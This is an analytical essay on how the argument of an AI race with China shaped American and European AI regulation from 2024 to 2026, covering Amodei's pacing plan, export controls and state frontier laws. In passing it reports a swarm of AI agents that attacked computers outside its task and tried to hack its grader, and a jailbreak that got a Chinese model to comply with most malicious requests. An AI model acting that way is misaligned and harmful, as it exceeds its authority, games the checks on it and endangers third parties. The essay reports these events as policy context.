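If an American company spends billions of dollars on a model and a Chinese agency steals the weights, the company has in effect trained the model for China. Amodei therefore wants stronger security at AI companies, and so do many people who dislike most other AI rules. Progress also leaks out in ways other than theft and distillation. ChinaTalk mentions blog posts about promising techniques, and ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties, which no security rule is likely to stop.

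A rough calculation shows how a security rule could protect the American lead even if it slowed American developers. The lead is six and a half months, or about 28 weeks. Suppose a theft would erase all of it, and a rule would delay American developers by one week. The rule would then save more time than it took, on average, if it reduced the chance of a theft by more than one in 28. A theft would actually erase less than the whole lead, because the thieves would still need chips to run the model and American companies would soon have a better one. If it erased only nine weeks, the rule would have to reduce the chance by more than one in nine, which still seems achievable for a company with weak defenses.

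Testing is less directly connected to the lead, since a test for dangerous biological knowledge doesn't prevent theft of the model. But testing can show that a model should go to defenders first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, only to selected partners. The Firefox browser's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. Restricting the release let defenders use the lead before attackers had anything similar.

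Some reformers also argue that regulated products will win more customers abroad. Wang and Bequelin make this case in a Project Syndicate essay that appeared in Spanish as *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*. They argue that people want to know that an AI system in a hospital or police station follows rules, and that they can challenge its decisions. Rules on liability, testing and incident reports may slow the release of some products but speed up their adoption. They add that America would lose a race to the bottom, because the Chinese state can force companies to share data on a scale that no democracy should copy.

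Wang and Bequelin are probably right about hospitals. They are less convincing about software developers, who have taken up Chinese models in huge numbers despite weak safeguards. Anthropic reports that when American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Yet companies such as DoorDash and Siemens have experimented with Chinese models. At least until something goes wrong, many customers seem to care more about price than safety.

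### Pacing within a lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a slowdown that combines restrictions on China with restrictions at home. Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

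He dismisses the pause that others proposed in 2023 because he thinks the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers could learn enough from today's models to make a pause worthwhile.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

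1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competition law restricts such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

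The second step depends on how far American companies are ahead of Chinese projects. Amodei warns that if the companies slow down by more than this lead, the Chinese projects will overtake them. He thinks China could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. So he would first widen the lead. According to Kumari, he believes this could be done over the next three to five years by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and remote access, and preventing the theft of model weights.

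Anthropic had laid the groundwork for this in its May paper, which describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls and American models are 12–24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese models are only months behind, and Chinese companies use cheap models and data centers to win customers around the world. In the paper, Anthropic asks the government to tighten controls, punish distillation and promote American exports. Four months later, Amodei added a request that American companies slow down.

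It does explain why a narrow lead is bad for safety. Companies that are level with a rival feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. So Amodei can't use up the whole lead. If the United States slowed down by the full six and a half months, it would end up in the neck-and-neck race his company warns against, with more dangerous models than today's.

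Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If each month of slowdown shortened the American lead by a month, and the United States wanted to keep a six-month lead, a two-year lead would allow 18 months of slowdown, a one-year lead would allow six, and today's lead would allow about two weeks. The lead would shrink more slowly if Chinese labs also slowed down for lack of American models to copy, but this effect would weaken as the crackdown on distillation succeeded.

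Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to audits and admit evaluators, and it would limit recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of progress. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". According to thezvi's summary, he answers the objection that China will catch up by saying that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of restraining China.

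Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is ahead of OpenAI, is preparing to sell shares to the public and describes its potential market as $30 trillion. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that investors expect the listing to value it at more than $2 trillion. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation protects its product. The slowdown itself is harder to explain by self-interest. An agreement that kept every company in its present place would benefit the leader, but the leader would also be delaying the most valuable models.

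### How far ahead is far enough

Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", almost the same words Sullivan used about chips in 2022. Qian objects that this gives no number. If nobody says how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down, officials can answer every proposal by saying that America needs to get further ahead first. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. The measures for getting ahead include faster American progress, even through recursive self-improvement, so a government could end up speeding up the process it meant to slow.

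Someone who favors pacing could answer by giving a figure for a sufficient lead, equal to the lead that the planned slowdown would use up plus a reserve. A 90-day delay that used up a full 90 days of the current US lead would leave about three and a half months. If that is an adequate reserve, the United States is already far enough ahead. Amodei's November proposals suggest that he thinks something like this, since he asks for a first waiting period of 60–90 days without making it depend on a larger lead. Anthropic has also begun to delay its own work.

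In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead over China in AI should be measured in compute rather than months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack argues that this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the work, because compute will then run the AI systems that serve as researchers, workers and, if necessary, soldiers. On this view, America could let China come closer in model quality and still have far more AI. But the advantage could shrink if export controls fail, an objection Parrack also discusses. China might also pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs divided.

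Naming a number might not satisfy Qian, who thinks the problem is mainly psychological. Officials who suspect China of hidden advantages won't trust an index that puts it six months behind. They could commit in advance, for instance by agreeing which measure to use and what lead would trigger a slowdown. Estimates of the lead are uncertain by months, so the trigger would need a wide margin, but it would still be harder to change than officials' feelings about the lead.

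Lifland objects that no American lead could be long enough. Lifland's group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, America would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This plan requires much more trust at the start than Amodei's, but it doesn't make safety depend on a lead that might never be large enough.

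### Who would gain from a slowdown

Sacks and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. LeCun thinks such rules would mainly hurt open models. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion article from the right, argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence standards more easily than newcomers. It recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive, for fear of fake news and spam.

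Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. President Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

Some of Amodei's proposals fit this charge poorly. He wants the government to be able to block his company's models, states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they obey the rules. A company that wanted comfortable regulation would normally ask for the opposite of all three. A waiting period before new models can help with research would also hurt the company with the best model most.

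The second step of Amodei's plan deserves more suspicion because it would let competitors agree on how fast to improve their products, and in most industries such agreements harm customers. If the leading companies set the limits, they could use them to hold back rivals. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. Amodei has since said that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution. The danger of capture is smaller if a public agency sets the limits and companies only supply information, though the agency would need enough expertise to disagree with them.

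Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks the winner in AI will be either the country that reaches superintelligence first or the one whose open-weight models everyone else builds on, and argues that Amodei's plan would hurt America in both contests. Leavy's objection about superintelligence holds only if the slowdown uses up America's lead, and a wait of a few months probably would not. ChinaTalk concludes that America could therefore regulate without an agreement with China.

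Leavy has a better case on open-weight models. A company can't recall a model that millions of people have downloaded, so a rule that requires a way to withdraw dangerous models would in effect ban the most capable open ones. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Lawmakers could limit the damage by applying the rule only to models above a high level of capability. American developers could then keep releasing smaller open models, although they might still lose users to Chinese models above the limit.

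The newsletter Dossier, in *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, agrees with Dodge and Hochberg that China would sign an agreement and ignore it. It compares this to the Paris climate agreement, which let China's emissions rise until about 2030. Amodei partly anticipates the objection. He would accept an agreement only if each side could verify it, or if it covered so little that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. A ban on using AI to make bioweapons might qualify. His proposed limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to verify. He compares it to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, but The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles. A data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

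### Whether controls provoke the race

Export controls may also push China into the race they are meant to help America win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", which would make an attack on Taiwan or on American AI more tempting. This danger grows as the controls succeed, which is a problem for a plan that depends on widening the lead.

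The New Indian Express makes a related criticism using the model by Roussel and colleagues. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Yet by the newspaper's count, Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing. If the model is right, evidence that AI is dangerous might slow China more than another round of chip controls would.

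Anthropic replies that talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead, because America then has more influence. The record of 2026 is mixed, since Beijing attacked the chip limits but still agreed to an AI dialogue. Controls give America leverage only if China can gain something by cooperating, and America offers China nothing if it promises to keep them whatever China does. America could instead offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but it would then have to accept a smaller lead, and Amodei's plan depends on the lead for safety.

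### Accepting the race or rejecting it

People who want AI regulation disagree about whether to appeal to national rivalry. Amodei accepts that America must stay ahead, and so do Wang and Bequelin, who write that a world dominated by Chinese AI would be more censored and more closely watched. Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead: "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" A country might have the best model for mathematics while its rival has more AI in its factories.

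Reformers who accept the premise of a race can win over politicians who would never support a bill about AI safety alone. Anthropic notes that in 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation. The vote is some evidence that the approach works, but the bill targeted Chinese companies, so it does not show that the same members would vote to restrict American ones.

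Accepting the race also has drawbacks for reformers. A reformer who says that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger has conceded that *V* is very large, and opponents can use that concession against any rule that might delay AI development by a few days. According to The New Indian Express, statements such as "whoever wins AI, wins" have a similar effect in the model by Roussel and colleagues. They set the winner's advantage to its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement that both countries would want to keep.

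Appeals to rivalry may also change who enforces the rules. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how American officials have begun to treat AI as a security matter, considering restrictions on open models and moving control over policy toward the intelligence agencies. Leicht thinks much of this is inevitable and the risks are real, but warns that it could concentrate power in agencies and political appointees. A reformer who wanted public audits and got secret ones would have a restriction without most of the public oversight. Appeals to rivalry would do little for rules about discrimination or children's safety, since these have no obvious connection to China.

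Critics who reject the idea of a race avoid these concessions. They can defend a rule by pointing to the harm it prevents, and they don't make an agreement with China harder by calling China an enemy. But they have to change the minds of officials in both parties, most of whom believe in the race, and opponents will call them naive about China. They also have to explain away real evidence of competition, such as distillation on a huge scale.

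A reformer can avoid much of this choice by arguing that even if a Chinese lead would be terrible, the proposed rule would barely affect the chance of one. That argument is enough to defend a duty to publish safety plans, whatever people believe about China, but not a long slowdown, which would affect that chance a great deal. Supporters of a long slowdown have to show either that China would slow down too or that losing the lead to China would be less dangerous than continuing at full speed.

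## What the argument has done to AI laws

American officials and companies cited a race with China, or with unnamed adversaries, in most of the big disputes over AI rules between 2024 and 2026. Several of those rules failed or came out weaker. The argument's effect on these outcomes is hard to judge, because politicians usually have more than one reason for a decision, and competition with China is easier to defend in public than a donor's complaint or a dislike of paperwork.

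If the argument changed an outcome, the people deciding should have changed their positions after hearing it, and the changes they made should help American AI develop faster. They should give the same reason in private as in public. Similar restrictions should also do better where nobody brings up China. Few of the cases below offer evidence on all of these points.

### California's veto of SB 1047

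SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, send their safety plans to California's attorney general, and be able to switch off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

The bill's opponents invoked China, most visibly on the website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for, but Governor Gavin Newsom named no rival country when he explained his veto on September 29, 2024, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it would apply strict standards to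 a large model's most basic functions while ignoring whether anyone used the model for risky decisions.

The complaint about small models is hardly the rivalry argument, since it implies that the bill covered too little. Newsom boasted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. That is a competitive motive, but if he feared losing companies, he may have been thinking of Texas at least as much as China. He may have heard the rivalry argument in private and found it persuasive, but nothing in his message supports that, and the industry had many other objections, beginning with the liability.

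### The repeal of Biden's order

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed a replacement called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

Trump would almost certainly have revoked Biden's order whatever anyone said about China, although the title of the order that replaced it refers to competition. In July 2024, the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. On the day he revoked it, Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders, most of which had nothing to do with technology. DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed Washington about Chinese AI, came out that same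 day, too late to have influenced him.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Cruz took up the idea in the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money. Supporters warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

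This was the argument's worst defeat, but the margin makes it look worse than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and musicians, but Blackburn withdrew because she thought the exemptions were too weak. After that, senators who liked the moratorium gained nothing by voting for it.

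Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium, largely because it would have stopped them from protecting their own residents. Opponents did not have to deny that China was a competitor. The rivalry argument lost because senators cared more about this concern, though many of them probably still believed the argument. Republican leaders tried to override state laws through the annual defense bill later that year and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

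Blackburn has since proposed a federal law that would override state AI laws but add protections for children, creators, conservatives and communities, which its supporters call the "4 Cs". Its sponsors evidently think an appeal to American leadership is not enough to get preemption through Congress.

### The order against state laws

After Congress refused, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies could win only if they were free of "cumbersome regulation". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the most burdensome laws and make the states that had them ineligible for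 some broadband money, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

Trump named China as the rival when he signed the order, though the order itself names no adversary. "We have to be unified. China is unified," he said, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025). He added that Xi Jinping did not face similar restraints, as States Newsroom's *Trump signs order intended to block states from regulating AI* (2025) reports. Taken at face value, this is an argument for one rule instead of fifty. Trump even said companies could get "disapproval too, but it's one source", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. But no federal standard existed to replace the state laws, so in the meantime the order could only remove rules.

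The order contains exemptions for state laws on child safety, on most aspects of data centers, and on a state's own use of AI. The White House added them after a draft circulated in November, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). They apply only to the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, but David Sacks promised at the signing that the administration would leave such laws alone. Trump, by contrast, singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI.

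Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for months before the order. This explanation partly overlaps with the rivalry argument, because the industry had been warning about China all along. The lobbyists may have succeeded because the warning was persuasive or because they had good access to the White House, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

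The order has achieved less than its wording suggests. A president cannot repeal a state law, and by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States kept passing AI laws, including several on the frontier models that Trump most wanted to protect.

### Colorado's rewrite

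Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state law on AI. It would have required developers and larger businesses to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, to assess the risks regularly, and to publish details of how they used AI. The legislature replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect, by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

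Under the new law, companies must tell people when software materially influences such a decision, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. It drops the earlier law's risk assessments and duty to prevent discrimination. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

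That lawsuit, filed on April 9, 2026, brought the rivalry argument into the dispute. In its complaint, xAI accused Colorado of putting its own political preferences above "the national economic and security imperative of American AI dominance", according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later, and one of its officials said that "America's success in the AI race" depended on removing barriers. The legal claims themselves were based on the Constitution. xAI argued that the state was forcing its views on developers, and the department relied on the guarantee of equal protection.

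The dates make it unlikely that the lawsuit shaped the new law. Governor Jared Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original in 2024, because he thought it too complex for businesses. Legislators tried twice in 2025 to agree on a revision. A working group that Polis convened published a draft on March 17, 2026, more than three weeks before xAI sued. The bill that legislators passed was almost identical to that draft, according to Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The most significant change, made in the weeks when federal pressure was greatest, made the text slightly stricter by cutting the time that companies get to correct a violation from 90 days to 60.

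Trump's December order is a better candidate, since it came before the draft. Priebe and Riley (2026), in *Colorado's AI Reset*, point out that legislators removed the same provisions that the administration had criticized. But businesses had complained about those provisions since 2024, so legislators would probably have removed them without the order. Priebe and Riley, lawyers at a firm that advises employers, conclude that business pressure and the working group shaped the substance of the changes, while federal pressure affected their speed.

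The bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the original law, gave a similar account. He blamed the original law's end on the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent, though he added that the Trump administration had taken a different direction on AI. When Polis signed the replacement, Rodriguez called the original "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He did not mention China in these remarks.

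### The order Trump did not sign

On May 21, 2026, a week after Polis signed Colorado's new law, Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI. The order would have let companies submit their most powerful models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Officials drafted it after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how well a model could find and exploit flaws in software. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that participation would have been voluntary and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both in favor. Trump called off the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, when executives were already on their way to Washington.

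Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he thought the order might interfere with that lead.

Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still attended briefings on the order, and officials believed he supported it. The night before the signing, he began to object that a future administration could make the voluntary review mandatory. He called Trump on Thursday morning, surprising the White House staff, and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, according to reports by Politico and others summarized in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Kahn adds that Sacks feared the tests would in practice work as a licensing system. The fear had some basis, because a week earlier Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested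 licensing AI models much as the government licenses drugs, though the White House chief of staff had rebuked him for it.

*The Washington Post* reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also helped to change Trump's mind with last-minute calls. Musk replied, "This is false", and said that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterward, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. These accounts are consistent if Trump had decided before he talked to Musk and Zuckerberg, in which case only Sacks's call could have mattered. Semafor's sources, however, credit Musk and Zuckerberg,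 and say that the industry succeeded by appealing to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some on the vice president's staff.

A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". The same source called the order "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Another source wondered why the Treasury would lead the search for software flaws when other agencies had more expertise. Government departments had also been fighting for weeks over who would test the models.

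If Trump hates regulation, he might have postponed the order even if nobody had mentioned China. Let *a* be the probability that he would postpone it after hearing the rivalry argument, and *b* the probability that he would do so without hearing it. As long as the argument never makes him less likely to postpone, the chance that it made the difference, given that he did postpone, is

(*a* − *b*)/*a*.

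If *a* is 80%, the chance is one in four when *b* is 60% and seven in eight when *b* is 10%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the White House knows the real ones. The remark about hating regulation suggests a high *b*. But Trump had let the order get as far as an invitation to the ceremony, and he changed his mind just after Sacks's call. Both facts suggest a lower *b*.

Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed an order after all. Its maximum review period was 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) describes the two versions as otherwise nearly identical and says both ruled out mandatory licensing. CBS News reports in *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* that the White House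 never released the May draft, so outsiders have to rely on people who saw it to compare the two.

The race with China was no less intense on June 2 than on May 21. If Trump had believed that testing models before release would make the United States lose its lead, he should have refused the second order too. The argument may be why the review was shortened by 60 days, since someone worried about speed would ask for that change. Even a 90-day review would have posed little danger to the lead, because a company in a hurry could have declined to take part, and Chinese developers could not have copied an unreleased model.

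### The September accord and Congress

Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. At the end of the month he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said that the United States was "leading by a lot". Later that day, he announced that he and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a safety accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among the signatories.

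The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check whether the controls work, and make a board committee responsible for reviewing the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and some of the companies were already doing parts of it. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time".

In May, Trump was afraid of losing the American lead in AI. In September, he gave that lead as a reason for not cooperating much with China: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Under the rivalry argument, a wide lead should make restrictions easier to accept. If the conclusion is the same whether the lead is fragile or comfortable, the size of the lead probably doesn't determine it.

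Still, Trump moved toward safety measures twice in 2026, once after Mythos and once after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Both times he accepted outside checks on AI companies but refused to make them compulsory. The rivalry argument seems to have influenced whether the measures were binding more than whether there were any.

A draft bill in Congress goes further than Trump's order. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published it on June 4, two days after Trump signed the order. For three years, the bill would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, though states could still regulate how people use it. In return, the largest frontier developers would have to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check their compliance every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours,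 Tech Times reports, and unions and consumer groups objected to the freeze on state laws.

The draft shows that an appeal for one national rule can lead to a fairly strict rule, since an audit twice a year is more than any state requires. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes another House bill, introduced in July, that could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals. Democrats were about to take control of Congress, and lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override stricter state ones, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

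### Frontier laws that passed anyway

Three large states adopted laws on catastrophic AI risk during this period. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all apply to the largest developers. California requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois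 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The two California bills make a good comparison because Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both and Governor Newsom decided on both. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, even though DeepSeek's release of R1 in between had made China look like a stronger competitor. This suggests that fear of China did not decide the veto, but SB 53 is also a much lighter law. It requires companies to disclose what they do about dangerous models, without SB 1047's power to switch models off or its liability for harm. Newsom had also commissioned advice from experts after the veto, which gave him more reason to trust the new approach.

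Hochul also negotiated changes that made New York's law less strict, bringing it close to California's and lowering the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million. When large states copy each other, they weaken the complaint about a patchwork of fifty different regimes.

In 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state rules could weaken American competitiveness, but by May 2026 it was pushing for state rules. The White House had approved this, according to people who spoke to Semafor. If they are right, even the administration did not think every state AI law would help China.

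Legislators who expected companies to bring up China may have left the strictest duties out of these laws before anyone objected. The final votes wouldn't show this, so a researcher would need early drafts and the legislators' own accounts of why they left duties out.

### Which harms the argument protects against regulation

The outcomes differ a good deal by the kind of harm that a rule is meant to prevent.

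| Harm | Main measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to children, sexual deepfakes | Take It Down Act; state child safety laws | The act passed, and Trump exempted child safety from his plan to override state laws |
| Discrimination by automated decisions | Colorado's AI Act | Repealed before it took effect; notices and a right to human review replaced it |
| Catastrophe | SB 1047; Biden's order; SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315; federal testing | Liability and the federal reporting duty failed; state reporting and audits passed; federal testing is voluntary |

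The argument has almost no force against laws that protect children. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and less than a month later it passed the moratorium on state AI laws. Many members voted for both, so they evidently did not see the race with China as a reason to tolerate fake nudes of teenagers. In its March 2026 plan for legislation, the White House again asked Congress to override state laws that conflict with a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance", but to leave states free to protect children. This exception is consistent with the argument, because child protection laws barely slow frontier development.

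Colorado's law against AI discrimination lost its main provisions, though it had little to do with training frontier models. Meanwhile, three states passed frontier-model laws, which directly affect the companies racing China. By the same logic, laws against discrimination should also have been fairly safe, and laws on frontier models should have been the most vulnerable.

One possible reason is that America also competes with China in using AI, and Colorado's law would have burdened that use. But the number of people affected may explain more. A frontier law affects a handful of very rich companies, some of which say they want regulation. Colorado's law would have affected thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, and state legislators hear from them directly. Discrimination is also a partisan issue in a way that children's safety isn't. A Justice Department official attacked Colorado's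 law as "woke DEI ideology" in the same press release that mentioned the AI race.

Who decides also seems to matter. The argument has been most effective with the president, who is responsible for national security and can stop an executive order after a single phone call. It has been less effective in the Senate and in state capitals, where advocates have to persuade dozens of people who answer to local voters. There are too few cases to be sure of these patterns, and Trump's own dislike of regulation could account for most of the difference between the White House and the states.

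### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act, the model for Colorado's original law, sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and lending. On May 7, 2026, a week before Polis signed Colorado's replacement, European negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone these duties from 2026 to 2027. Priebe and Riley stress that the agreement delays the duties but does not reduce them.

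Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) presents the European delay and American preemption efforts as signs of the same worry about overregulation. The European agreement came too late to influence Colorado's draft, which was public by March.

Europeans who wanted the delay talked mostly about competitiveness. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, the former central banker Mario Draghi had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology, partly because of its own rules. Dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause the following summer. Their reasoning differs from Trump's because Europe is trying to catch up in AI rather than protect a lead, and the United States is as much its rival as China is.

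The negotiators also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. A government with no rivals might postpone a rule for the same reason. If competitiveness alone had decided the matter, the negotiators would have had more reason to cut the duties than to delay them. They also kept the main duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. In Europe, as in the American states, the rules on automated decisions were relaxed before those on the most capable models.
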